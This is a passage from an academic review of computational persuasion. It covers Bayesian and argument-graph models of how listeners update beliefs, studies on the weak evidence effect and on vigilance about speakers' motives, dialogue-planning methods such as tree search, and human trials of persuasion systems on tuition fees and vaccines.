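Refinement describes a conservative Bayesian who takes every posit as conclusive proof. If the Bayesian belief in the formula is 1, the listener removes a share $1-\alpha$ of their doubt, so $k = 1-\alpha$. This explains why repetition works under refinement with $k$ below 1. A Bayesian who has already heard an argument learns nothing more from hearing the same argument again. (*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains language models to play judges who under-react.)

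Other listeners trust the speaker's stated probabilities. Forecasts are *calibrated* if events happen as often as predicted, so that 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) ask how a forecaster with an agenda would use a small permitted calibration error when the listener takes forecasts at face value. In the case they analyse most fully, the forecaster overstates high probabilities and understates low ones. In the courtroom example, an average error of 5 percentage points is enough to raise the conviction rate from 60% to 70%. The forecaster gives 70 defendants a 50% probability of guilt, although only 30 of them (43%) are guilty, and correctly gives the other 30 defendants a probability of 0.

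The judge in the original example also knows what each piece of evidence means, whereas a listener often gets both the evidence and its interpretation from the persuader. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the listener starts with no view of what causes what, and the sender can supply accurate data with a false causal explanation. Checking the facts would not protect this listener, because the error is in the step from the facts to the conclusion.

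### When a weak argument lowers belief

If a listener expects a persuader to use the best argument available, a weak argument counts against the claim. A juror who hears a prosecutor call only one witness, with circumstantial evidence, may conclude that the prosecutor had nothing better and become more inclined to acquit. Psychologists call this the *weak evidence effect*. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) asked whether the effect depends on what the listener expects of the speaker.

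The Stick Contest is a game designed to make the strength of evidence visible. Five hidden sticks are each between 1 and 9 inches long, and a judge must decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. Two contestants can see the sticks, and each shows the judge one of them. The judge knows that the first contestant wins if the decision is "longer" and the second wins if it is "shorter". A 6-inch stick from the first contestant is weak evidence for "longer", and a 9-inch stick is strong evidence.

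The model has a speaker who chooses among the five real sticks according to their effect on a *literal listener*, one who treats any stick as a random draw. The speaker shows stick $u$ with probability

$$P(u) \propto L_0(\text{goal} \mid u)^{\beta}$$

where $L_0$ is the literal listener's belief in the speaker's goal after seeing $u$. If $\beta$ is 0, the speaker picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, the speaker becomes ever more likely to pick the most persuasive stick. A *pragmatic listener* works backwards from this rule, by Bayes' theorem, to what the hidden sticks must be like.

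A simple case shows how large the effect could be. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, a literal listener who sees a 6-inch stick puts the probability of "longer" at 0.54. A listener who is certain the speaker has shown the longest stick knows that no stick exceeds 6 inches. Only 126 of the 4,651 possible sets with a longest stick of 6 inches have an average above 5, so for this listener the probability of "longer" is under 0.03.

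Barnett and colleagues recruited 804 people online and analysed the 723 who finished and passed attention checks. Participants first saw an example set of sticks, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches long, and said which one each contestant would show. They then acted as the judge and marked their belief on a slider from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. The researchers showed different participants first sticks at different distances from the midpoint.

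About two thirds of the participants (485) expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When they saw the weakest favourable stick, they moved against the contestant who showed it, to an average of 34.7. The other 238 expected something weaker and stayed at 50.1. So the backfire appeared only among people who thought the contestant would have shown better evidence if there had been any. Even their average was far above the 3% that full confidence in that assumption would imply.

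The formal comparison of models is weaker evidence than the split between the two groups, which the main rival model does not explain. In that model, which has no speaker, people compare evidence with a minimum acceptable strength and lower their belief when it falls short. The best speaker-based model scored −16.4 and the rival −13.3 on a measure that penalises complexity, where lower is better, but each score had a standard error of more than 9. A speaker-based model that did not use what participants had said they expected did no better than the rival.

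That split is still a correlation, because Barnett and colleagues didn't assign people their expectations. Participants who expected weaker sticks may have differed in other ways, such as how much effort they made, although their written explanations suggest that many had thought about it. Everyone also considered the contestants' choices before acting as judge, which may have prompted suspicion.

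A long argument can cause suspicion too. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues showed 60 people text messages in which a character mentioned an action and gave either no reasons or four good ones. When the action was trivial, such as ordering a takeaway, participants who read the reasons inferred that the sender had expected disapproval, and they did not expect the recipient to view the action more favourably. For a serious decision, such as moving to a new flat, the reasons did make them expect a more favourable view. In neither case did the reasons make the expected view less favourable overall. The study measured participants' predictions of a character's opinion, not their own opinions.

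A persuasion system that updates beliefs by refinement would not capture either effect, because under refinement a weak posit can only raise belief in the argument stated, and four supporting posits can't be less persuasive than three.

### Allowing for motives

*Epistemic vigilance* means taking a speaker's competence, honesty and motives into account when deciding how much to believe them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues coined the term in *Epistemic Vigilance*, where they argue that people have a set of mental mechanisms for it because communication would otherwise leave them too exposed to misinformation.

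Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, turned the part about motives into a Bayesian model. The speaker recommends an action and weighs the reward to the listener, $R_L$, against the speaker's own, $R_S$:

$$R = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

Here $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure altruism. The listener knows roughly how benevolent the speaker is and what the speaker stands to gain, and infers from the recommendation how good the action would be. A large commission makes a recommendation likely even if the product is bad, so it "explains away" the recommendation and, in the earlier figures, lowers the ratio from 4 to about 1.125. The commission matters less if the speaker cares about the listener.

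*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two tests. In the first, 626 people in the United States judged advice about a credit card, a house or a medicine. For the credit card, the adviser was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses reduced trust, but less so when the relationship was closer. The average ratings for the 16 combinations of relationship and incentive correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or more in all three scenarios.

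But a much simpler rule, subtracting the size of the incentive from the adviser's benevolence, did just as well. It explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, against 31.7% for the Bayesian model. The second test distinguished between the two by having the adviser and the listener share the reward, for instance by splitting the bonus equally. The subtraction rule implies that bigger bonuses should still reduce trust, but they increased it among the 555 people in this test, as the Bayesian model predicts.

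This shows that people don't automatically discount every incentive, but they may not be doing Bayesian calculations, since they could subtract the incentive in one situation and add it in the other. The conditions also favoured vigilance. The instructions stated the incentives outright and, in the second test, explained that the rewards were linked. The researchers then excluded 83 people who had not understood that link.

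Vigilance is harder when speakers hide that they have selected the evidence. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), recent work by Fang and others finds that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit the way listeners infer more than is said. *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026) also reports limits in how people reason from deliberately misleading clues, in a game where they guess a rectangle's size and position.

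### Arguing less with a machine

The persuader in this field is usually a computer, and people may treat a computer differently from a person who makes the same argument. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments that Tomaino and S. Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the participant's initial position.

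People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in trying to change an AI's position because they think it is fixed. Arguing back makes people think of reasons for their existing opinion, which strengthens it.

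Three variations fit this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to persuade their partner. It disappeared when participants received a message they could not answer. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes, so it is unclear how much of the persuasion in a typical conversation this mechanism explains.

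Other studies disagree about when the label matters. A news report from Stanford (2025) describes work in which Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them, because they considered an AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading. This difference in vigilance arises without a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with Tomaino's result for one-way messages. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports an experiment with 955 people in which labelling the persuader an AI or a human expert made no difference. An expert is a more demanding comparison than a fellow participant, and people may think an expert is as hard to persuade as a machine. Reason, an American magazine, reported a debate experiment in which people who believed their opponent was an AI moved further towards agreement. But these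 people had guessed whether their opponent was an AI, so a third factor, such as the style of the arguments, could have influenced both the guess and the agreement.

Tomaino's mechanism also differs from the Bayesian models above because arguing back changes which other arguments the listener has in mind, while those models change how much weight the listener gives to the persuader's argument. In an argument graph, the listener's own memory would supply extra attackers on the persuader's posits, and more of them when the listener thinks the persuader is human.

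### Would adding the persuader repair the models?

Hahn and colleagues observed in 2009 that logic-based theories of argument had paid little attention to the source. The same is true of the update rules in the previous two sections, because the user model records what the listener believes about each argument but not the persuader's evidence, beliefs or motives. Suppose a doctor who has read the trials posits that a vaccine is safe, and a salesman who doubts it posits the same argument to earn a commission. The graph represents both as a single argument, so the rule predicts the same effect on the listener. A modeller can give the salesman a smaller $k$, but has to choose the value by hand.

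Adding the persuader's real evidence and beliefs to the model would distinguish sincere posits from insincere ones. It would not improve the forecast of what the listener will believe, because the listener can't see that evidence or those beliefs. For example, a salesman who passes for a doctor is as convincing as a doctor. The added information would be useful for judging whether the persuader is honest and whether the listener's new belief is well founded.

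To forecast belief, the system needs to know how the listener sees the persuader. For each argument, it would store how likely the listener thinks this persuader would be to state it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities would replace $k$. This change would cover several patterns that the existing rules miss. Firm disbelievers would give up a smaller share of their doubt, an argument would be weaker if the persuader earned a commission, and a feeble argument from a motivated speaker could have a ratio below 1 and lower the listener's belief.

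Those numbers are hard to find. In the Stick Contest everyone knows that the maximum is 9 inches, so a 6-inch stick is plainly weak, but nobody knows how strong an argument for eating a banana could be. A listener with low expectations may also be impressed by an argument that disappoints somebody else. A third of the participants in the contest didn't expect the strongest stick, so the system would also have to work out which kind of listener it had.

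Listeners may also reason further ahead. Barnett and colleagues point out that a persuader who knows that people distrust strong advocacy could hold back the best argument to appear neutral, and a listener could anticipate this. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) shows that a listener's conclusion can depend on how many steps ahead they reason. In its example, a banker tells a businessman that a firm is solid, in a way that contradicts the image the bank has always projected. A non-strategic listener trusts the banker because of the contradiction, while a strategic listener asks why the banker would go to such trouble and concludes that the firm is not solid.

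Some arguments also need very little trust. Pulapura and colleagues quote the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that the premises of an argument, not trust in the speaker, are supposed to give the listener reason to accept the conclusion. A user who hears that a sugar rush is brief can check this against their own experience. The persuader's motive then affects only what the user should infer about the arguments left unsaid. A repaired model would have to apply the discount only to the premises that the listener can't check and to the persuader's selection of arguments.

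An experiment could test the repair by running the same dialogue with different stated motives for the persuader. Before the dialogue, participants would estimate how likely a persuader with the stated motive would be to use each argument if it were false. If the repair works, those estimates should predict better than a single value of $k$ how much each argument changes each participant's beliefs.

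## Choosing which argument to state next

An update rule predicts what the listener will believe after each possible posit. To choose between posits, the persuader also needs a measure of how good each resulting belief state is. Hunter uses *expected utility*. The designer gives each persuasion goal $g$ a number $U(g)$ for how much it is worth, and a dialogue that leaves the listener in belief state $P'$ scores

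$$EU = \sum_g P'(g)\,U(g)$$

Take the cup cake listener again, with a graph of only two arguments: A for the banana, and B for the cup cake, which attacks A. Suppose the designer values "A and not B" at 10 and "A and B" at only 4, because someone who finds both arguments good may still eat the cup cake. With these invented utilities, the strict rule gives:

| | A only | A and B | B only | Neither | Expected utility |
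|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Posit A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 8.2 |
| Posit B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Positing B is a very poor choice here. Under Hunter's rules, the persuader never gains by stating an attacker of its own goal, so the best case within the model is one-sided. The naive rule leaves belief in the goal unchanged, and the other three either ignore the posit or lower belief in the arguments it attacks.

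This reasoning covers one posit at a time, but the strict rule has a loophole when the persuader makes several. Suppose the goal is for the listener to believe they should cycle to work, but the listener believes to degree 0.8 that the train is better, which blocks the goal. The persuader announces that a storm will close both the cycle path and the railway, and belief in both options drops to 0. The persuader then announces that the storm will miss the town, and the listener stops believing in the storm. A real listener would go back to believing that the train is better, but the strict rule has no reinstatement, so this listener does not. The persuader can now posit cycling and succeed.

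### Objections the listener already holds

Persuaders bring up objections because the listener may already hold them. Chalaguine and colleagues require a persuasion system to handle the user's objections and doubts. In an argument graph, the system can do this by positing only the reply (the sugar rush is brief), without the objection. But in conversation, the reply usually reveals the objection, so the persuader has to weigh the listeners who already hold it against those who would hear it for the first time.

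Ratings from Rahwan and colleagues' first experiment give a rough estimate of when to raise an objection and answer it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average belief was 0.82 before the objection, 0.50 after it and 0.70 after the reply. If listeners who already hold the objection start at 0.50, answering it raises their belief by 0.20. Listeners who have never thought of it start at 0.82, so hearing the objection and the reply lowers their belief by 0.12. Raising and answering the objection would then increase average belief if more than about three in eight listeners already hold it.

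Hadoux and colleagues have the user raise objections by picking them from a menu. In response to the claim that universities should keep the £9,000 fee, the menu lists four objections, including that fees are unfair and that education used to be free. Only the objections that the user picks count as moves in the dialogue, so the model leaves out any effect of reading the list. But the list gives a user who had thought only of unfairness three more reasons to disagree.

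### Planning for several possible listeners

*Automated planning of simple persuasion dialogues* (Black, Coles and Bernardini, 2014) deals with a persuader who doesn't know what the listener believes. The persuader has a list of complete sets of beliefs the listener might hold, each with a probability. After each statement, the listener honestly answers whether they now accept the persuader's goal, given their own beliefs and everything the persuader has stated. The dialogue ends when they say yes. A strategy's chance of success is the total probability of the belief sets for which it convinces the listener.

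In one example, either of two pairs of beliefs can establish the goal. Beliefs *a* and *d* establish it unless the listener also believes *c*, and *b* and *c* establish it unless the listener also believes *a* or *d*. The persuader can state *a*, *b* and *c*, but not *d*.

| The listener believes | Probability | State *a* and *b* together | State *b*, then *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0.4 | Fails | Succeeds after *b* |
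| *d* | 0.4 | Succeeds | Succeeds after *a* |
| *a* and *c* | 0.2 | Fails | Fails |
| *Chance of success* | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Both strategies contain the same two statements. Pausing after *b* helps because the listener who believes *c* says yes at that point and never hears *a*, which would have blocked the route. No strategy can do better than 0.8, because a listener who believes both *a* and *c* has both routes blocked from the start.

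Black and colleagues solve such problems with an automated planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a desired one. They use it to find any strategy with a chance of success above zero, then repeatedly to find a better one until none exists. On a randomly generated problem with eight beliefs to state and 256 possible listeners, the planner found the best strategy in 33 seconds and had proved it optimal after 70 seconds in total. With nine beliefs, the total rose to 41 minutes.

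The listener in this set-up never argues back. In *Planning for Persuasion*, Black, Coles and Hampson look for strategies that win against an opponent who does, whatever that opponent says. With eight arguments there are about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$ possible strategies, so they search only the 94,586 that fix the order of the persuader's statements in advance. In one of their examples, an argument answers an objection but also lets the opponent work out a new counterargument. Holding that argument back until it is needed, instead of stating it at once, raises the persuader's guaranteed chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. Daub (2018), in *Generating Policies for Persuasion Dialogues*, extends this work to strategies that change with the opponent's replies.

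### Revising the user model during the dialogue

When a listener says no, the persuader learns something about the listener's beliefs. *Reasons and Options for Updating an Opponent Model in Persuasion Dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) compares two ways for a persuader to revise its list of the sets of beliefs the listener might hold. A *basic* persuader adds each of its statements to every set on the list. A *smart* persuader also deletes any set that would have produced a yes when the real listener said no. This conditions on the listener's answer, as the exercise-class system did when it asked whether the user had a job. Both persuaders give up once they can no longer convince a listener who holds any of the sets on the list.

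Black and Hunter prove that if the real listener's beliefs are on the list, revision doesn't affect who is persuaded. For any fixed order of statements, the basic persuader, the smart persuader and one who states everything all convince the same listeners. But the smart persuader may give up sooner on listeners it can't convince, which matters when users tire quickly.

If the listener's real beliefs are missing from the persuader's list of possibilities, a smart persuader can give up just before it would have succeeded. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, the listener believes *a* and *b*, and would accept the goal on hearing *e*. The persuader's list contains three possibilities: *b* and *e*, *b* and *d*, or *c* alone. It states *a*, and the listener says no. A listener with either of the first two sets of beliefs would have said yes, so the smart persuader deletes both. No remaining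 statement would convince a listener who believed only *c*, so it stops. The basic persuader keeps all three possibilities, states *e* and succeeds.

Each deletion was logically correct, but together they removed "*b* and *e*", which was nearly right about this listener, and left only a possibility that was entirely wrong. A persuader could guard against this by reserving some probability for listeners who are not on the list. *Opponent Modelling in Persuasion Dialogues* instead proposes making the model more complete, by using experience from earlier dialogues to add arguments that the opponent is also likely to know.

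### Searching the tree of possible dialogues

*Strategic Sequences of Arguments for Persuasion Using Decision Trees* (Hadoux and Hunter, 2017) represents all possible dialogues as a *decision tree*. The tree branches at *decision nodes*, where the system chooses a posit, and at *chance nodes*, where the user replies. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete dialogue. If the tree is small, the system can score every complete dialogue and work backwards. One standard method averages over the user's possible replies at each chance node and takes the best branch at each decision node.

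There are too many possible tuition-fee dialogues for this. A user who sees four objections can tick one or more of them, which gives 15 possible replies, or choose one of two null options (agreeing, or disagreeing for a reason not listed). If the user had these 17 replies and the system had ten possible posits on each of three turns, there would be almost five million dialogues. A graph of more than 100 arguments allows far more.

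Hadoux and colleagues therefore explore only part of the tree, using *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method best known from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The search repeats four steps:

1. *Selection*: starting from the current point in the dialogue, the algorithm moves down the part of the tree it has already built, choosing posits by a formula explained below, until it reaches the edge.
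2. *Expansion*: it adds the possible next moves to the tree at that point.
3. *Simulation*: it plays out the rest of the dialogue, inventing replies for the user, without adding these moves to the tree.
4. *Backpropagation*: it scores the finished dialogue and uses the score to update the average reward of every move on the path that led there.

The selection formula, called UCB1, balances posits that have done well against posits that the algorithm has hardly tried. In its standard form, it picks the posit with the highest value of

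$$\bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the posit's average reward so far, $n$ is how often the algorithm has tried it, and $N$ is the number of tries for all the posits at that node. Suppose one posit has averaged 0.60 over 60 tries and another has averaged 0.55 over ten. Their values are 0.98 and 1.47, so the algorithm tries the second posit next, in case its average is low only by bad luck.

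Before each posit, the system runs 1,000 simulations and then makes the move with the highest reward. Users wait half a second to five seconds. After the real user replies, the search starts again from that reply.

### Concerns

Two listeners can believe the same arguments equally strongly and still respond to different ones. Hadoux and colleagues describe a fundraiser for a hospital charity who stops someone near a university. The fundraiser can say that donations pay for cancer research or for hearing equipment. The passer-by probably believes both, but if they are a professor, they are likely to care more about research. Research is then a *concern*, meaning something that matters to the listener and that an argument raises or addresses.

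For the tuition-fee arguments, the researchers drew up a list of concerns that included student finances, education, fairness and the economy. They asked at least 40 people per group of arguments to assign one to three concerns to each argument. For each argument, they kept the concerns that got more than half as many votes as the most popular one.

They then asked another 110 people to rank the concerns. On average, education came first, student well-being second and government finances last. The same people took a ten-question personality test and gave details such as age, sex, student status and number of children. For each pair of concerns, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from these answers what share of similar people would rank one above the other. The classifier for the economy and fairness, for example, uses scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism. A new user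 can answer the short questionnaire instead of ranking every concern.

The researchers trained one classifier for each pair of concerns, more than 50 in total, on data from 110 people. They chose how complex each classifier should be using cross-validation, which tests a classifier on data held back from its training. This reduces the risk of fitting noise, but splitting 110 people by personality still leaves small groups.

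### The reward

The system scores a simulated dialogue by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reward} = \text{concern score} \times \text{final belief in the goal}$$

The final belief comes from the rule for attacked and reinstated belief. The concern score compares the arguments the system stated with the alternatives it passed over. For each of the system's turns after the first, the calculation pairs every concern $C$ that the stated arguments raise with every concern $C'$ that only the alternatives raise, and finds the share of people who rank $C'$ at least as high as $C$. The turn's score is 1 minus the average of these shares, and the concern score is the average of the turn scores.

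In the researchers' example, the system has four possible replies on its first scored turn, each raising a different concern, and states two of them. A quarter of people prefer either of the unused concerns to either of the used ones, so the turn scores 0.75. The next turn also scores 0.75, so the concern score is 0.75. If the final belief in the goal is 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Hadoux and colleagues chose a product so that a low value for either factor would give a low reward, and they note that other combinations are possible. The system therefore doesn't simply maximise belief. A dialogue ending with a belief of 0.65 and a concern score of 0.95 would have a reward of about 0.62, higher than that of the dialogue above. If concerns matter because they make arguments more convincing, it would be more natural to include them in the update rule, where they would change the predicted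 belief.

The concern score also reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the system states every available reply, because no concern is left unused. In the example, stating all four replies would raise the first turn's score from 0.75 to 1, however little the user cared about the extra concerns. The researchers had intended the score to favour arguments that cover a few important concerns over arguments that cover many minor ones.

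### Simulating the user's replies

During the search, the system has to guess which objections the user would pick. It does this in three steps for each argument it has stated:

1. *Sample*: for each possible objection, it draws a degree of belief from the beta curves fitted to the survey, and keeps the objection if the value is above 0.5.
2. *Order*: it ranks the remaining objections by belief and by how much the user is likely to care about the concerns they raise.
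3. *Filter*: it draws a random number between zero and the number of remaining objections, and keeps that many from the top of the list.

The filter allows for users who don't raise every objection they believe. A simulated user who believes three objections may raise none, the top one, the top two or all three. Hadoux and colleagues argue that these steps cover any behaviour that depends on belief and preference, and that enough simulations should therefore produce a strategy that works with real users.

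Besides covering every reply, the simulation needs to give each one about as often as real users do, because the search averages over replies. If real users nearly always raise their main objection, simulated users who often stay silent will make risky posits look safe. The sampling step also draws each belief separately, so simulated users combine views at random, whereas a real person who thinks fees are unfair probably also thinks they leave students with too much debt.

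### What the reward leaves out

The reward does not depend on whether the goal is true. Hadoux and colleagues built one graph for keeping the tuition fee and another for abolishing it, and their system argues against whichever position the user holds. Many arguments appear in both graphs, typically defending the goal in one and attacking it in the other. Designers can restrict a graph to arguments they consider true, but the search still chooses among them by their effect on the listener, so the chosen arguments can mislead even if each one is true.

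These methods also don't account for how long the belief lasts. The reward uses belief at the end of the dialogue, and Black and colleagues' planner counts a listener as convinced as soon as they say yes. In the example with two routes to the goal, the listener who believes *c* says yes after hearing *b*, but would change their mind if anyone mentioned *a*, even the next day. The persuader itself believes *a*, and the best strategy depends on this listener not hearing it.

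The reward also leaves out the user's own aims. The concern score measures only how well the arguments match what the user cares about. A user who worries about debt will hear arguments about debt, whether or not the conclusion is good for them. A system can therefore earn a high reward while leaving the user worse off, which is one reason people worry about manipulation.

*Bi-party decision theory* addresses this gap by giving the user a separate utility function. Donadello, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Utility Prediction in Argument-Based Computational Persuasion*, illustrate it with a dialogue about eating less red meat. The user picks one of two replies, and the system then picks one of two final arguments:

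| User's reply | System's final argument | Value to system | Value to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Option 1 | 2 | 2 |
| First | Option 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second | White meat | 4 | 7 |
| Second | Fish | 6 | 4 |

The method assumes that each side picks what is best for itself at each turn. After the second reply, the system would choose fish, which is worth only 4 to the user. The user therefore gives the first reply, and the dialogue ends with a value of 3 for the system and 6 for the user. White meat would have been better for both, at 4 for the system and 7 for the user, but the system can't commit to offering it. The method can therefore miss an outcome that both sides prefer, although Donadello and colleagues describe it as a good compromise between the two.

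The method also needs data on what users value. Donadello and colleagues group earlier users by their answers, ask a new user a few questions to find the best-fitting group, and fill in the remaining values with that group's averages. In the red-meat example, a user who rates white meat at 8 and fish at 7 fits a group that likes animal protein, so the other two options get that group's averages, 5 and 4.

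### How errors in the user model mislead the search

A search over posits can turn a small error in the user model into a bad strategy, because it favours whatever the model overrates. Suppose the system has two possible replies to an objection, and the user would believe either to degree 0.7. The first provokes no further objection, but the second provokes one that the user believes to degree 0.6, which the system can answer with an argument the user believes to degree 0.9. Under Hadoux and colleagues' formula, belief in the uncontested reply stays at 0.7, while belief in the contested one ends at 0.96, so the search would tend to favour the contested reply. In the reinstatement experiments, confidence in an argument ended lower after such an exchange, so the model probably ranks the two replies in the wrong order.

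Even if the model's errors are unbiased, the system will tend to overestimate the effect of the posit it chooses. Suppose ten posits would each raise belief by 0.05, and the model's estimates of these effects have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The posit with the highest estimate will, on average, appear to raise belief by about 0.13, and more than half of that is error. Decision analysts call this the *optimiser's curse*. It happens because choosing the highest estimate favours posits whose effects the model has overestimated. Running more simulations doesn't help, since they all use the same wrong model.

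Testing a strategy on the simulated users that helped to produce it would hide these errors. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026), which applies Monte Carlo tree search to conversations with language models, avoids this by never letting the planner consult the simulated user used for evaluation. This stops a strategy from scoring well just by exploiting quirks of that simulated user, but the simulated user can still respond differently from real people. In *UP-NRPA* (2026), for example, the simulated listener for a charity appeal is a language model instructed to start out unwilling to donate and to give money if convinced. How easily it is convinced depends on the language model and its assigned persona.

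A planner also needs a user model that correctly predicts how each argument changes belief, as well as the final belief. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, points out that most persuasion studies measure belief only before and after a conversation, and so miss where in the dialogue it changed. A user model could match both measurements but attribute the change to the wrong argument, and a strategy based on that model would then repeat that argument.

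## Tests of argument-based persuasion systems on people

A persuader that plans with a user model will choose arguments badly if people don't judge them as the model assumes. Polberg and Hunter studied how people judge arguments, using the two flu-vaccine dialogues mentioned earlier. Hadoux and colleagues then tested a complete persuasion system on people in dialogues about university fees.

### Judging a dialogue stage by stage

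Polberg and Hunter recruited 69 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read dialogues between two fictional people rather than arguing themselves. There were two dialogues, and 11 participants judged both, which gave 40 sets of answers for each. Each dialogue grew over five stages. At every stage, participants rated each statement, explained their rating, and said whether each later statement was a reason for or against each earlier one.

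The first dialogue is about whether hospital staff need flu shots. C and E attack B, while D and F answer C and E:

| Stage | Statements added | Winner by Dung's test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: Staff do not need flu shots. B: They are often exposed to the virus, so a shot would be good for them. | B |
| 2 | C: The virus is only airborne, so a mask is enough. | A |
| 3 | D: It also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough. | B |
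| 4 | E: The vaccine causes flu. | A |
| 5 | F: It only has side effects that resemble flu. | B |

A reader who judged only by this graph would change sides four times. None of the 40 participants changed sides on B. At all five stages, 36 agreed with it and the other four disagreed. On A, 30 people disagreed and seven agreed throughout.

The participants were relying on what they already thought about vaccines and viruses. Someone who never believes that a mask is enough has no reason to give up B at stage 2. This supports modelling the listener's beliefs as well as the argument graph. It gives weaker support to the probabilistic approach as a theory of how people judge arguments, because any set of ratings can be written as one number per argument. Only added constraints, such as rationality and coherence, can be tested, and the results for those were mixed.

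People also disagreed about how the arguments in the graph were related. At stage 1, 18 participants called B a reason against A, as the researchers intended, and 18 called it a reason for A. The second reading became less common later but still made up 31.5% of answers over the whole dialogue. Only seven people identified all the intended attacks at every stage. Polberg and Hunter think the task confused some participants, especially at the start. Even so, a persuasion system that presents B to weaken A relies on an attack that many listeners may not see.

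The second dialogue, about whether the children's vaccine is safe, contained more technical claims, and a few more people wavered. On the statement that the vaccine is safe, seven of 40 participants moved at least once between agreeing, disagreeing and being undecided. Most of the people whose changes the researchers examined had come to believe false statements, such as that the vaccine contains mercury compounds. The dialogue ended with the correction that manufacturers had removed the mercury-based preservative over 15 years earlier, but some participants couldn't check this, and some took it as an admission that the preservative had been dangerous.

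Rosenfeld and Kraus (2016), in *Providing Arguments in Discussions on the Basis of the Prediction of Human Argumentative Behavior*, tested whether acceptability predicts which arguments people choose to use. In one experiment, participants read what two speakers had said in each of six scenarios and picked which of four further arguments they would use next. In another, they discussed flu vaccination with a chatbot, with both sides limited to a fixed list of arguments. According to Polberg and Hunter, the chosen arguments were free of conflict 78% of the time, but many choices, and in some cases most, did not fit the theory's stricter predictions. Rosenfeld and Kraus also built an agent that used the theory to suggest arguments to people during a chat, and few of them found it helpful. Polberg and Hunter object, plausibly given their own results, that the researchers or their annotators drew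 the graphs, so some apparent failures may come from participants who saw different attacks between the arguments than the graphs showed.

The theory does better when readers know little about the case. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren (2014) wrote short scenarios. In one, a politician says independence would make a region poorer, and a financial expert presents a document that shows otherwise. Most readers of the short versions sided with the second speaker. In longer versions, another source cast doubt on the second speaker's evidence, and most readers said they could not tell who was right. But different people read the two versions, so nobody had to change a view they had already stated.

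### The university-fees trial

Hadoux and colleagues tested whether a user model helps a persuasion system change views that people have already stated. They wrote the 146 arguments by hand, drawing on online forums and newspapers, and estimated users' beliefs from the survey described earlier. They recruited 261 other British people aged 18 to 70 and got usable results from 245.

Of these, 126 talked to the strategic system, which used tree search to choose its posits, with a reward based on belief and concerns. The other 119 talked to a system that picked its counterarguments at random. Both systems used the same graphs, menus and protocol. Before and after the dialogue, users marked how far they opposed or supported abolishing the £9,000 fee on a slider from −3 to 3. The first answer could not be 0, so the system always had a position to argue against. In both groups, about 79% of users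 wanted to abolish the fee, and the system argued for keeping it.

| | Strategic system | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 126 | 119 |
| Moved towards the goal | 65 (51.6%) | 58 (48.7%) |
| Did not move | 9 (7.1%) | 17 (14.3%) |
| Moved away from the goal | 52 (41.3%) | 44 (37.0%) |
| Average belief shift, in slider points | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average size of change in either direction | 0.308 | 0.321 |
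| p-value for the change in belief | 0.018 | 0.836 |

(The article's text says that 55.77% of the strategic system's users moved the intended way. In its table, that figure applies only to the 104 users whose dialogues counted as complete, a term explained below.)

The p-value is the probability of a change at least as large as the observed one if the dialogues had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, only the strategic system changed beliefs significantly. Hadoux and colleagues take this to suggest that their system is better at changing belief in favour of the goal. They also call the results modest and in need of improvement or replication, and note that few systems could win over most people on a topic as controversial as tuition fees. They were more confident in the abstract of their 2021 preprint, where they called the strategic system "superior". In the abstract of the 2023 journal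 version, they say only that the study compares the two systems.

### Significant in one group but not in the other

To show that one system is better, a study has to compare the change in one group with the change in the other. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ, because each p-value comes from comparing one group's change with zero.

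Suppose, with partly invented figures, that the average shifts for the two systems are 0.16 and 0.14, each with a standard error of 0.075. The first is 2.13 standard errors from zero (p = 0.03) and the second is 1.87 (p = 0.06), so only the first is significant at the 0.05 level. But the difference between them is only 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.11 (p = 0.85), which is no reason to prefer either system.

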